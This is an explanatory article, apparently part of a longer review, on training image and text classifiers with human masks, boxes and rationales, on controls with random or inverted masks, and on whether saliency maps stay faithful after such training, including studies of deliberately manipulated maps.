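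When all the training images had boxes, networks usually produced better saliency maps but lost some accuracy. In one of the exceptions, an X-DNN's share of saliency inside the boxes rose by 7.2 percentage points and its F1 score rose by 1.4 points. Larger gains in accuracy would have been surprising, because the training and test photographs come from the same source. If people often stand next to bicycles in both sets, a person is useful evidence for "bicycle", and a network that ignores the person loses that evidence.

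Rao and colleagues then kept the boxes on only 1% of the VOC training images (25 images). The share of saliency inside the boxes still rose by up to 23.0 percentage points, and the F1 score fell by 0.3 points. With boxes on 10% of the images, the results were very similar to those with boxes on every image. At 7 seconds per box and 2.8 objects per image, 25 images would take about eight minutes to annotate.

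Ross and colleagues found that 50 masks could change the rule that a small network used on synthetic images. The VOC result extends this to real photographs and much larger networks, but only for the saliency map. It doesn't show that the networks stopped using the background. The result also depends on the measure. With 1% of the boxes, the overlap measure improved by only 1.4, while the F1 score fell by 2.5 points.

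### How rough the boxes can be

To test rough masks, Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%, then evaluated the networks with the original boxes. The enlargement barely affected networks trained with the Energy loss, but those trained with L1 got steadily worse as the boxes grew, because L1 also rewards saliency on the added background.

Some of the VOC test images also have complete outlines, which Rao and colleagues used to measure how much of the saliency inside each box fell on the object itself. The Energy loss did better than L1 with every type of network. This result is the best reason to use boxes instead of outlines, which take eleven times as long to draw. But the researchers used the outlines only for evaluation, so the comparison doesn't show how much more a network would gain from training on them.

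Enlarging a box is also a mild kind of error. The mask still contains the whole object, so the loss never penalises the network for using it. If a box cut off a bird's head, or an annotator forgot to draw one around a second bird, the loss would penalise relevant features. A hurried annotator can easily make such mistakes, and the experiment with enlarged boxes gives little evidence about their effect.

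### Cheap masks against a shortcut

Waterbirds-100 tests whether a few boxes can correct a network that uses the background. Rao and colleagues drew on boxes for a random 1% of the training images, in which every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. These are the test accuracies for B-cos networks with the loss applied to pixel-level maps:

| Training | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | All test images |
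|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 43.4% | 37.2% | 68.7% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 37.0% | 69.5% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 40.4% | 71.2% |

The paper presents waterbirds on land as the worst group, where the Energy loss produces a gain of 12.7 percentage points. But in the full results, landbirds on water were harder for this network both before and after training with masks, and the gain for them was only 3.2 points.

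An ordinary ResNet-50 improved more when Rao and colleagues applied the Energy loss at its last layer. Accuracy rose from 53.7% to 60.7% for waterbirds on land and from 39.6% to 56.1% for landbirds on water. When they used the same few boxes but applied the loss to the network's noisy pixel-level maps, accuracy for waterbirds on land fell from 53.7% to 47.9%.

The researchers also reversed the task, training the networks to classify the background and treating everything outside the bird's box as relevant. In the training images, waterbirds and water always appear together, so the two tasks have the same images and labels and differ only in their masks. Without masks, the B-cos network assigned 43.4% of the waterbirds on land to the water class. With the Energy loss, this rose to 56.1% when the masks marked the bird and fell to 37.2% when they marked the background. Boxes on 1% of the images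 can therefore push a network towards classifying by the bird or by the background.

The effect is still weak. Even the best of these networks misclassified about four in ten birds in the wrong habitat, when guessing would misclassify half. Roder and Schweighofer later got better results by using rough masks to swap the backgrounds of the training images, which brought accuracy on the worst group above 90%. They used more masks than Rao and colleagues, so the comparison is not controlled. But much of the difference probably comes from how the masks were used, because swapping backgrounds removes the shortcut from every training image, while an explanation loss on 1% of the images leaves it in place in the other 99%.

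## Whether gains in accuracy come from the content of the masks

Training with masks may make a network more accurate by teaching it which features matter. It may also do so whatever the masks mark, because an explanation loss restricts the network's gradients and competes with the prediction loss. Either effect can reduce overfitting, as Drucker and Le Cun showed with a gradient penalty that used no masks. Comparing training with masks to training without them can't show which explanation is right.

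### The control

The deciding test is to repeat the training with the same loss, network and images, but with masks that carry the wrong information or none:

- Random masks keep the loss and remove the information. If accuracy rises as much as before, the content of the masks contributed nothing.
- Inverted masks mark the irrelevant features as relevant. If the content matters, they should do worse than no masks at all.
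- Generic masks, such as a bright spot at the centre of every image, need no annotator. If they do as well as human masks, there was no reason to mark each image separately.

Random masks can reduce accuracy below that of ordinary training, because some methods make the network answer without the features a mask leaves out, and a random mask will often leave out features the network needs. Correct masks can therefore outperform random ones without improving on ordinary training. A fair test also includes ordinary training and, ideally, training with a regulariser (a penalty against overfitting) that uses no masks.

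The content of the masks clearly mattered on Waterbirds-100, where masks over the bird and masks over the background had opposite effects on the same network. The best-known case where the content did not matter comes from visual question answering.

### HINT and visual question answering

In visual question answering, a network receives a photograph and a question and chooses an answer from a fixed list. It can often do well without using the photograph. If most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", it can get most of them right by always choosing "tennis". In the dataset VQA-CP v2, the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets, so a network that relies on this shortcut does badly on the test set. Because the shortcut depends on the wording of the question, a mask over the photograph can discourage it only indirectly.

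HINT, short for Human Importance Aware Network Tuning, is meant to make a network rank image regions by importance as people do. It uses the human attention maps that Das and colleagues collected with blurred photographs. An object detector first picks out regions of the photograph and describes each one by a vector. The network's sensitivity to a region is the gradient of the right answer's probability with respect to that vector, summed over its entries. HINT compares the regions two at a time and adds a penalty whenever the network's sensitivities rank them in a different order from the human maps.

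Suppose people rate the importance of three regions as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the network's sensitivities to them are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The network ranks the second region above the third, as people do, but it ranks both above the first, so two of the three pairs add to the loss.

A similar method, Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), only divides regions into important and unimportant ones. It adds one penalty when an unimportant region affects the right answer more than an important one does, and another when the region that most affects the right answer affects a wrong answer even more.

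Both methods had raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by eight to ten points. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether the human annotations caused these gains. They continued training an already trained network on the annotated questions and averaged the results of five runs. They made inverted maps by subtracting each human importance value from 1, and random maps by drawing each value between 0 and 1, either once or afresh in every round of training.

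| Further training | VQA-CP v2, training | VQA-CP v2, test | VQA v2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human maps | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, inverted maps | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random maps drawn once | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| HINT, random maps redrawn every round | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| Regulariser without maps | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

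The maps were inverted by subtracting every importance from one, which reverses the order of the regions. HINT uses only that order, so the inverted maps trained the network to prefer exactly the wrong regions. This lowered test accuracy by 0.2 points. The results for SCR were similar, with 49.1% for human annotations, 49.2% for inverted ones and 49.1% to 49.2% for random ones. The differences between the versions of each method were not statistically significant, but all the versions were significantly better than the original network.

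The versions of HINT also got mostly the same questions right. The version trained on human maps and each control were both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of test questions, while the controls agreed with each other on 94% to 97%. The human maps may therefore have corrected some answers while making about as many others wrong.

### Why useless maps helped

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to forgetting. Further training with any of these losses lowers accuracy on the training questions of VQA-CP v2 by roughly 6 to 14 points. They argue that part of what the network forgets is which answers are common. Forgetting this helps on VQA-CP v2, where the common answers differ between training and test, and hurts on VQA v2, where they don't. In the last column of the table, every version did worse than the original network, which fits this account.

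To test the idea, they devised a regulariser that pushes the scores of all answers towards zero, including the score of the right one:

L = BCE(P, A) + BCE(P, 0)

P is the list of scores, A marks the right answers, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a prediction loss for networks that score each answer separately between 0 and 1. Applying the second term to a fixed 1% of the questions gave an accuracy of 48.9%, and applying it to all of them gave 48.2%.

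This shows that the gain does not need masks, but it is weaker evidence for forgetting as the mechanism. Suppose an answer is right for a fraction q of the questions of some type, and the network goes by the type alone. When the regulariser applies to every question, the average loss for a score p is

−q log p − (2 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = q/2. Without the regulariser it is lowest at p = q. Halving every score leaves the most common answer on top, so the regulariser can't remove the shortcut by changing the ideal scores. It must work through the course of training, which the experiments don't examine. The loss of training accuracy is also a poor guide to the gain. The regulariser cost 6 points and HINT with human maps cost 10, for much the same test accuracy.

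The human maps had some effect on which regions the network used. Shrestha and colleagues counted how often a correct answer depended most on a region of the photograph outside the three most relevant ones. Even with human maps, this happened for 70% of correct answers with HINT and 80% with SCR. It happened more often when they trained on wrong maps.

### A method that fails with random masks

Ying and colleagues ran the same control on VISFIS, which combines Sufficiency, Uncertainty and two explanation losses. They used three datasets and, like the makers of VQA-CP v2, changed the common answers between training and test:

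| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random objects hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| VISFIS, correct masks | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VISFIS, random masks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Random masks did worse than no masks, partly because Sufficiency then requires the model to give the right answer from an image that may lack the relevant objects. The second row is a fairer comparison, since there a program hides random objects and nobody has to supply a mask. VISFIS was 1.9 to 4.7 points more accurate than that method, so the content of the masks does improve accuracy, but by less than the comparison with random masks suggests. The gain was largest on CLEVR-XAI, whose computer-generated scenes have exact masks, and smallest on VQA-HAT, which uses Das and colleagues' maps.

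HINT's ranking loss barely improved accuracy on these datasets, possibly because Ying and colleagues selected their models on validation questions with the same common answers as the training set. A model that stops favoring those answers scores lower on such questions, so this procedure would tend to reject the kind of model that gained most on VQA-CP v2.

### The objection that the tests were flawed

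Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that experiments like these underestimate how much masks help because the networks often lack the information that the masks mark as relevant. The networks receive a list of detected objects instead of the photograph. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, the mask marks an object described as a horse, and training rewards the network for using that object to answer "cow".

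In Reich and Schultz's version of GQA, only 30% of the training questions and 26% to 27% of the test questions came with a correct description of every relevant object. The masks were also too broad. Matching objects to annotations by location alone marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, compared with 2.6 when the researchers also checked what the objects were.

For training, they corrected the wrong descriptions, added the missing objects and marked only those that matched in both location and content. They left the test inputs as the detector had produced them, but measured accuracy separately on questions for which those inputs were complete. These are the results on such questions when the common answers differ from those in training:

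| Method | Original inputs and masks | Corrected inputs and masks |
|---|---|---|
| No masks | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| Attention matched to masks | 55.3% | 66.2% |
| VISFIS | 57.6% | 68.8% |

The corrections turned HINT's loss of 1.1 points into a gain of 1.6 and raised VISFIS's gain from 1.7 points to 6.3. Reich and Schultz are right that bad inputs can hide the benefit of masks.

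They also have some evidence that the content of the masks matters. When they trained on corrected inputs but matched the masks by location alone, accuracy was lower than with stricter matching, by 2.4 points for VISFIS, 2.2 for attention, 0.7 for HINT and 0.4 for SCR. Only the masks differed between these runs, but the comparison isn't perfect because matching by location gives graded scores, while the stricter matching gives only the highest or lowest score.

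Missing information could explain why Shrestha and colleagues found that human maps did no better than random ones, but not why random maps raised accuracy by eight points. Answering Shrestha and colleagues would take a run with corrected inputs and random masks, which Reich and Schultz don't report.

Correcting the inputs, which requires detailed annotations of the training images, also raised accuracy by 6.6 points without any masks. The best masks then added slightly less than that. The reply's results support VISFIS more than HINT, because with a second type of network, HINT lowered accuracy by 2.2 points even after the corrections, while VISFIS raised it by 2.8. On VQA-HAT, where the annotations are much sparser, the corrections did not consistently help.

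### Human marks on faces, irises and X-rays

For image classification, the CYBORG experiments include most of these controls. Boyd and colleagues showed 363 online workers pairs of faces, one real and one computer-generated. The workers chose which was which and marked the regions that supported their choice. They were right 69.2% of the time, and the researchers kept only the marks from correct choices, which left 1,821 training images. The test set had 100,000 real faces and 600,000 fakes from six image generators. The paper describes all six generators as absent from training, but one of them, StyleGAN2, had produced half of the fakes the workers saw.

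Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, added two tasks. One was to tell real irises from fake or abnormal ones, with 765 training images and hand-drawn marks. The other was to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, with 1,988 training images and the eye-tracking data from REFLACX. They trained three types of network ten times each. The table gives the AUC averaged over the three types, where 0.5 is guessing:

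| Masks | Faces | Irises | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 0.881 | 0.735 |
| Human marks or gaze | 0.696 | 0.922 | 0.757 |
| Automatic outline of the face, iris or chest | 0.587 | 0.897 | 0.741 |
| Automatic outline of eyes, nose, mouth and so on | 0.661 | – | – |
| Random noise | 0.611 | 0.888 | 0.716 |
| Inverted human maps | 0.559 | 0.825 | 0.498 |
| Bright spot at the centre | 0.729 | 0.863 | 0.734 |

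For irises and X-rays, the content of the masks matters. Human maps beat every substitute on all three types of network, while noise helped little or not at all and inverted maps clearly hurt performance. An X-ray classifier trained to avoid the places where radiologists looked was no better than guessing. However, the human maps gave only modest gains, about 0.04 for irises and 0.02 for X-rays.

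On faces, the central spot gave better results than the human marks with every type of network. Boyd and colleagues explain that they had aligned and cropped the faces, so the eyes, nose and mouth were always near the centre. One fixed spot therefore covers roughly the area that people mark on average.

Much of the gain on faces did not depend on the location of the marks, since noise alone produced nearly half the improvement that human marks did. Boyd and colleagues write that inverted maps were worse than ordinary training on all tasks, but on faces two of the three types of network did better with inverted maps than with none.

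The advantage of human marks over noise on faces also depends on tuning. The figures for human marks use a form and weight of the explanation loss chosen separately for each task and type of network. With one setting for all tasks and networks, human marks averaged 0.621 on faces, barely above noise. The same setting still gave 0.911 on irises and 0.752 on X-rays.

Boyd and colleagues also measured how many extra labelled images would make up for the lack of human maps. To match CYBORG, ordinary training needed 2.4 to 2.6 times as many images on irises and 5.3 to 6.1 times as many on X-rays. On faces, ten times as many were not enough. The saving in images seems largest on faces, but human maps were least necessary there because the central spot worked better and required no human marking.

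### Eye tracking and hand-drawn marks

In *VISER*, published in March 2026, Dowling and colleagues used the same 765 iris images in a harder test. For each of seven types of fake or abnormal eye, they trained 12 networks without that type and measured how often the networks missed it.

Eye-tracking masks were the only ones that lowered the average miss rate, and nearly all of that improvement came from two of the seven types of fake. The best of these masks used only people's first impressions, with stray glances removed. They lowered the miss rate by about 36 points on printouts and on artificial eyes, but by an average of only half a point on the other five types. On printed pictures of eyes with patterned contact lenses, the miss rate rose by 16 points. Four of the seven changes were statistically significant improvements, and none of the increases was significant. Still, the 95% confidence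 interval for the overall miss rate ran from 42% to 93%, so the benefit for a new kind of fake is very uncertain.

Hand-drawn marks had done much better in the earlier CYBORG experiments, where they raised the AUC from 0.881 to 0.929 with the same images and the same type of network. But those networks had trained on all seven types, and AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. *VISER* counts misses at one strict threshold, on a type left out of training. The marks may help a network detect the kinds of fake it was trained on without helping it detect new ones.

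Dowling and colleagues tested whether gaze maps help because they are more spread out than hand-drawn marks. They blurred the marks until the spread matched, but the blurred marks still didn't lower the miss rate. They did not train on random maps or on gaze recorded from a different image, so some of the benefit could come from a general pattern of looking that is similar for every eye. The central spot lowered the AUC on irises in the CYBORG experiments, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation.

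### Rationales for text classifiers

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained sentiment classifiers on sentences from film reviews and tested them on that source and on four other collections. They compared explanation losses on the attention weights of the network's top layer with losses on attention combined across all layers. In a further version, they required the explanation loss to be close to the lowest value it could reach. The F1 scores are averages over 15 runs:

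| Training | Same source | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Rationales, top layer | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rationales, all layers | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Rationales, all layers, low loss required | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |

Rationales did not change accuracy on the original source but raised it by 0.2 to 2.1 points elsewhere. The largest gain, on the long reviews in Movies, came mainly from fewer bad runs. With the top-layer loss, the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points.

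The last row tests whether the content of the masks matters. Requiring a low loss across all layers made the classifiers rely more on the rationale words, according to every attribution method that Ferreira and colleagues tried, but accuracy fell below that of ordinary training on all five collections. The versions that improved accuracy barely changed that reliance. The small gains therefore don't seem to come from using the words that people consider important. Regularisation could explain them, as it does for HINT, but the main results include no random rationales to test that.

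Nguyen and colleagues found that training on human highlights did not improve classification, so there was no gain to explain. They compared training on the highlights with penalising spread-out attention and with using automatic maps that favour nouns, verbs and adjectives. On restaurant reviews, the automatic maps made attention agree with the human highlights more closely than training on the highlights did. Nguyen and colleagues did not test random maps.

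Kamp and colleagues compared broad and strict hate-speech masks, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the masks' content because only the choice of marked words differed. The broader masks usually helped more, but they also restrict attention less, so the difference might come from a weaker constraint instead of better information.

### Radiologists' boxes

Expert annotation does not guarantee a gain in accuracy either. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, from May 2026, used VinDr-CXR, a collection of more than 18,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists drew boxes around abnormal areas. The experiments covered seven findings, such as an enlarged heart, each with roughly 1,000 to 3,000 positive images. They compared ordinary training with seven forms of explanation loss at four values of λ, training 224 networks in total.

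Median accuracy was about the same for every value of λ, while average accuracy fell slightly as λ rose. For fluid around the lungs, the one finding for which the paper plots accuracy during training, the best validation accuracy was about 1% lower with the explanation loss. The saliency maps became more concentrated inside the boxes. A control with random boxes or boxes from other patients, which was not run, would show how much of this change depended on the individual boxes, although there was no gain in accuracy for it to explain.

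The explanation loss also has a problem. It equals one minus the share of the most salient half of the map that lies inside the boxes. Raising λ should therefore increase that share, but the share fell as λ rose from 0.25 to 1. The paper defines the most salient half as a map of ones and zeros, which has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so training could not reduce the loss as written. The code presumably keeps the original saliency values for the pixels in that half.

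The training and test images came from the same collection, so even if the boxes had stopped the networks from using a shortcut, these accuracy figures would probably not have shown it.

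## Whether a corrected saliency map means a corrected model

Training with radiologists' boxes moved saliency into the boxes without raising accuracy. The networks may have started to rely on the abnormal areas, or they may have used each image much as before while only their maps changed.

When saliency moves onto the marked features, people who train with masks usually conclude that the network now uses those features. This conclusion requires the map to be faithful after training as well as before. An attribution method that works well on ordinary networks may fail on a network trained to lower a loss computed from that method's own maps.

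### Networks trained to show false maps

Some researchers have trained networks to show false maps on purpose. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took three large pretrained image classifiers and continued training them with this objective:

L = L_pred + λ · (1/D) · Σ_d (s_d − m_d)²

Here s is the saliency map, m is the mask and D is the number of values in the map. This is an ordinary explanation loss, except that the mask marked the border of every image instead of an object.

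With Grad-CAM maps, the training worked on 82% to 97% of 10,000 validation images, depending on the network. Accuracy, which had been 72% to 76%, fell by only 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points. The image borders rarely show the object, so the networks can't have switched to classifying by them, and the maps must have been wrong.

Heo and colleagues tested whether changing the saliency map had changed the model, using a network they had retrained to remove saliency from the pixels that were originally most salient. They altered pixels in different orders and recorded how quickly the prediction weakened. When they altered pixels in the order ranked by the original map, the predictions of the original and retrained networks weakened almost identically, so the retrained network still relied on the old pixels. Using the new map's order weakened the prediction less than altering pixels at random.

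Heo and colleagues' example with income data is closest to how developers would use masks. A classifier's saliency map gave high importance to race and sex. They trained the classifier further with a mask that pushed the saliency of those two features to zero. The map then looked fair, and accuracy was essentially unchanged. A developer who honestly wanted to remove the bias with a negative mask would do almost the same thing and see the same result. Heo and colleagues say the bias was hidden, not removed, but the pixel test they report covers only an image classifier.

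These experiments show that an explanation loss can produce a false map, but not that it usually does. A border contains too little information to classify an image, so the networks could match the mask only by producing a false map. When a mask marks the object, a network can lower both losses by using the object to classify the image.

Checking with a second attribution method catches some false maps. When three networks were trained to move their Grad-CAM maps to the image border, maps from layer-wise relevance propagation also moved there in at most 6% of images. Gradient maps did not move there in two of the networks, but in the third they did in 92% of images. Averaging the gradients over many noisy copies of an image made fooling harder, and training a network to produce a convincing false map then lowered its top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among its five best guesses)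 by around 10%.

### Why the same predictions allow different maps

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain how two classifiers can agree on every prediction and have completely different maps. In their example, a bank scores loan applicants by

0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income

The gradient is (0.9, 0.1), which exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. For every applicant, 0.4 · income − taxes equals zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity without changing any score:

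0.9 · gender + 400.1 · income − 1,000 · taxes

The gradient now makes gender look negligible. In fact the two financial terms almost cancel out, and gender matters exactly as much as before.

Real data leave the gradient similarly free. Photographs occupy a small part of all possible pixel values, because neighbouring pixels usually vary together. Suppose real images vary in only d directions out of D. Training determines how the output changes in those d directions, but the gradient in the other directions can take almost any value without affecting a prediction on a real image. Anders and colleagues prove that, for any classifier and any target map, another classifier exists with the same outputs on all the data and a gradient map close to the target. After rescaling, the mean squared difference between the two maps is at most d/D.

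The theorem proves that such a classifier exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. In experiments by Anders and colleagues, training did find close approximations. They trained image classifiers to produce saliency maps in the shape of the number 42, which changed accuracy by only about 0.2%. The same false shape appeared in maps from input gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

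Training can also lower an explanation loss by changing gradients in directions in which real images never vary. This adds to the problem that *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* identified, where the gradient is zero at every training point but the output still changes between those points. Anders and colleagues' remedy is to keep only the part of the map along directions in which the data vary. For small colour photographs, estimating those directions took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

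Saliency maps can also change without any change to the network. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that barely visible changes to a picture of a dog could give it the saliency map of a picture of a cat, while the network's output stayed almost constant. This worked for six attribution methods. They trace the problem to the curvature of the surface formed by images that share the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a tiny step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot.

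This objection to mask training is weaker, because these were ordinary networks and someone had searched for the damaging change to each image. But it means a good map for one image is poor evidence about the map for a nearly identical one. Dombrowski and colleagues made the maps more stable by replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve when computing them.

### X-rays with a misleading hospital or camera angle

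Viviano and colleagues tested whether saliency maps and model behaviour diverge even when nobody is deliberately causing it. Four of the five researchers had developed GradMask, and the group began by assuming that good maps accompany good generalisation. They compared ordinary training with GradMask, Ross and colleagues' penalty, ActDiff and its adversarial variant, and training on images with shuffled backgrounds. If the assumption were right, methods that improved accuracy under distribution shift would also move saliency into the masks.

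The first test used simple pictures containing one or two crosses. In the training set, the position of a small box indicated the number of crosses, but in the test set it indicated the wrong number. Ordinary training produced an AUC of 0. Among the other networks, those whose maps overlapped more with the crosses generally did better, as expected. The exception was networks trained on shuffled backgrounds, which learned the task although their maps still highlighted the box.

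The main tests used real X-rays. In the first, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two hospital collections. One collection supplied 90% of the unhealthy patients in the training set but only 10% of those in the test set. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. In the second, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The masks were boxes around the pneumonia.

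To measure overlap, Viviano and colleagues compared each mask with an equal number of the most salient pixels. These are the averages over ten networks, with maps from input gradients:

| Training | Hospital shortcut: AUC | Overlap | View shortcut: AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled backgrounds | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
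| Adversarial variant | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

A network that follows a shortcut that has reversed does worse than guessing, with an AUC below 0.5. With the hospital shortcut, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap, but shuffled backgrounds gave the highest AUC with slightly less overlap than ordinary training. With the view shortcut, ActDiff had the highest AUC but its overlap fell, including when measured with integrated gradients and occlusion (covering parts of the image). GradMask had the best maps but did no better than guessing, so choosing a network by its maps would have missed the one with the highest AUC.

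Several methods made the model worse when the training data contained no shortcut. ActDiff lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for enlarged hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia. On pneumonia, the adversarial variant lowered it to 0.65, and shuffling backgrounds lowered it to 0.50. GradMask and the penalty from Ross and colleagues changed it by at most 0.01.

The comparison between methods is less reliable than the comparison between maps and accuracy. The automatic search for settings set λ to 0.0001 for Ross and colleagues' penalty, the lowest value in its range, so the penalty may have had little effect on the AUC of 0.57.

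ActDiff's large gain on the view shortcut has a similar problem. When Viviano and colleagues repeated the search over a wider range, the selected λ was about 10⁻¹², and the test AUC was still 0.71. They suspect that even a tiny penalty is powerful when the masks are small. But the gradient of this penalty with respect to the hidden values has length λ, so at 10⁻¹² it can hardly have affected training. Part of the gain probably came from something else, perhaps a learning rate hundreds of times lower than in ordinary training. Whatever the cause, AUC rose by about 0.5 while the maps got worse.

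Viviano and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch. The first is that the filters a convolutional network learns inside the mask can also respond to similar patterns outside it. The second is that a mask can't remove a shortcut inside the marked area. For instance, the direction of the beam changed the average appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used only small medical datasets with large shifts.

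Their gains also depended on validation data in which the shortcut was reversed. When they gave the validation set the same shortcut as the training set and fixed λ at 1, then on the view shortcut every method did worse than guessing. They recommend taking validation data from a different environment, which can be done without knowing what the shortcut is.

### When plausible maps go with right answers

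Ying and colleagues argue that plausibility helps only when the map is also faithful. In computer-generated scenes with exact masks, the correlation between a network's accuracy and the average plausibility of its maps was 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. They also sorted 4 million predictions by the faithfulness of their maps. Among predictions with the most faithful maps, those with the most plausible maps were right about 90% of the time, and those with the least plausible maps about 12.5% of the time. Among predictions with the least faithful maps, plausibility made almost no difference to accuracy.

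Ying and colleagues measured faithfulness by keeping or removing the objects with the highest saliency and checking how the network's confidence changed. If a map is plausible and passes this test, the network gives much the same answer when it can use only the relevant objects. The test therefore gives evidence about the network's behaviour, which is probably why faithful maps predict accuracy so much better. Ying and colleagues also point out that this link may not be causal.

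Their comparison of training methods shows how loosely the two goals are connected. Alignment is a loss that rewards similarity between the map and the mask, and plausibility is the rank correlation between them, multiplied by 100. The test questions have different common answers from the training questions:

| Training | Test accuracy | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 28.8 |
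| Alignment | 41.6% | 37.2 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9% | 16.3 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3% | 8.6 |
| VISFIS (all objectives) | 43.8% | 22.7 |

Alignment improved both accuracy and the maps, so a loss on the map can be useful. But Sufficiency, which trains on the relevant objects alone, was almost as accurate, though its maps were much less plausible. VISFIS was the most accurate, even though its maps agreed with the masks less than ordinary networks' maps did.

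Ying and colleagues also asked whether any of these measures could predict accuracy on the shifted test. Accuracy on ordinary test data correlated with it at 0.86. Adding plausibility, faithfulness, and tests of how networks respond to the removal of relevant or irrelevant objects did not improve the prediction. Ordinary accuracy would be a much worse guide if a shortcut were strong enough to raise it.

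### Four measures of the same networks

Dembinsky and colleagues created that situation in experiments presented in 2026. They pasted pictures of clothing at random positions on small photographs and trained networks to name the clothing. The outline of each item was known exactly and served as its mask. They added one of three shortcuts:

- a coloured square in the upper left corner
- a background whose subject, such as ships or frogs, went with the type of clothing
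- a colour tint over the whole image

The shortcut matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One test set had the same shortcut, and in another it appeared at random. As the shortcut became stronger, ordinary networks did better on the first test set and worse on the second.

The researchers trained networks with each of four objectives separately and with all four together. Sufficiency used images of the clothing alone, and Uncertainty used images with the clothing covered. The other two were losses on the input gradient. Invariance was the share of saliency outside the clothing, and Alignment was one minus the cosine similarity between the saliency map and the mask.

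For each network, they measured four things:

- **Robustness:** accuracy on the test set with random shortcuts.
- **Reliance:** accuracy on images showing only the clothing, minus accuracy on images showing only the shortcut.
- **Plausibility:** the share of saliency on the clothing.
- **Fidelity:** whether the most salient pixels really matter most to the prediction.

For fidelity, they replaced pixels in order from most to least salient, and then started again and went from least to most salient. After each step i, they checked whether the predicted class was still the same. With M_i = 1 if it survived in the first order, L_i = 1 if it survived in the second, and n steps in total:

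fidelity = Σ_i (L_i − M_i) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

A faithful map scores highly because replacing the most salient pixels changes the prediction early, while replacing the least salient ones changes it late. The cube gives more weight to early steps, so with 20 steps, the first counts six times as much as the tenth.

Sufficiency improved robustness most, by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, but made the saliency maps only slightly more plausible. The gains were clearest for coloured squares and strong background shortcuts, and the networks also relied more on the clothing. Invariance and Alignment changed the maps most, raising the share of saliency on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but they improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

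Even these accuracy gains may be slightly overstated. For each objective, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values of λ and reported the one that gave the highest accuracy on the random-shortcut test set. Choosing the best result on the test set tends to exaggerate an improvement, which matters more for a gain of 1.6 points than for one of 4.8.

How much the maps improved also depended on the attribution method. Training on input gradients improved other gradient-based maps in much the same way. It had weaker and less consistent effects on maps from LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which measure how the output changes when the input is altered. This pattern is expected if training changes the gradients more than it changes how the network uses the image.

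Fidelity did not reliably improve when accuracy or plausibility did. With the strongest background shortcut, Sufficiency made networks more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six attribution methods. With the strongest coloured square, the combined objective improved robustness, reliance and plausibility, but fidelity again fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had shifted further towards the clothing than the networks had.

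They relate their results to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it. Agreement with a mask is some evidence of what an ordinary network relies on, but weaker evidence for a network trained to agree. The reliance test is a more direct check, which shows the network the object and the shortcut separately. It requires someone to know what the shortcut is and isolate it. Dembinsky and colleagues could do this because they had planted the shortcut.

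### Shortcuts spread over the whole image

Sufficiency succeeded elsewhere but not on the colour tint, because foreground-only copies keep the tint on the clothing. Invariance and Alignment were more competitive on the tint, but their gains were still small.

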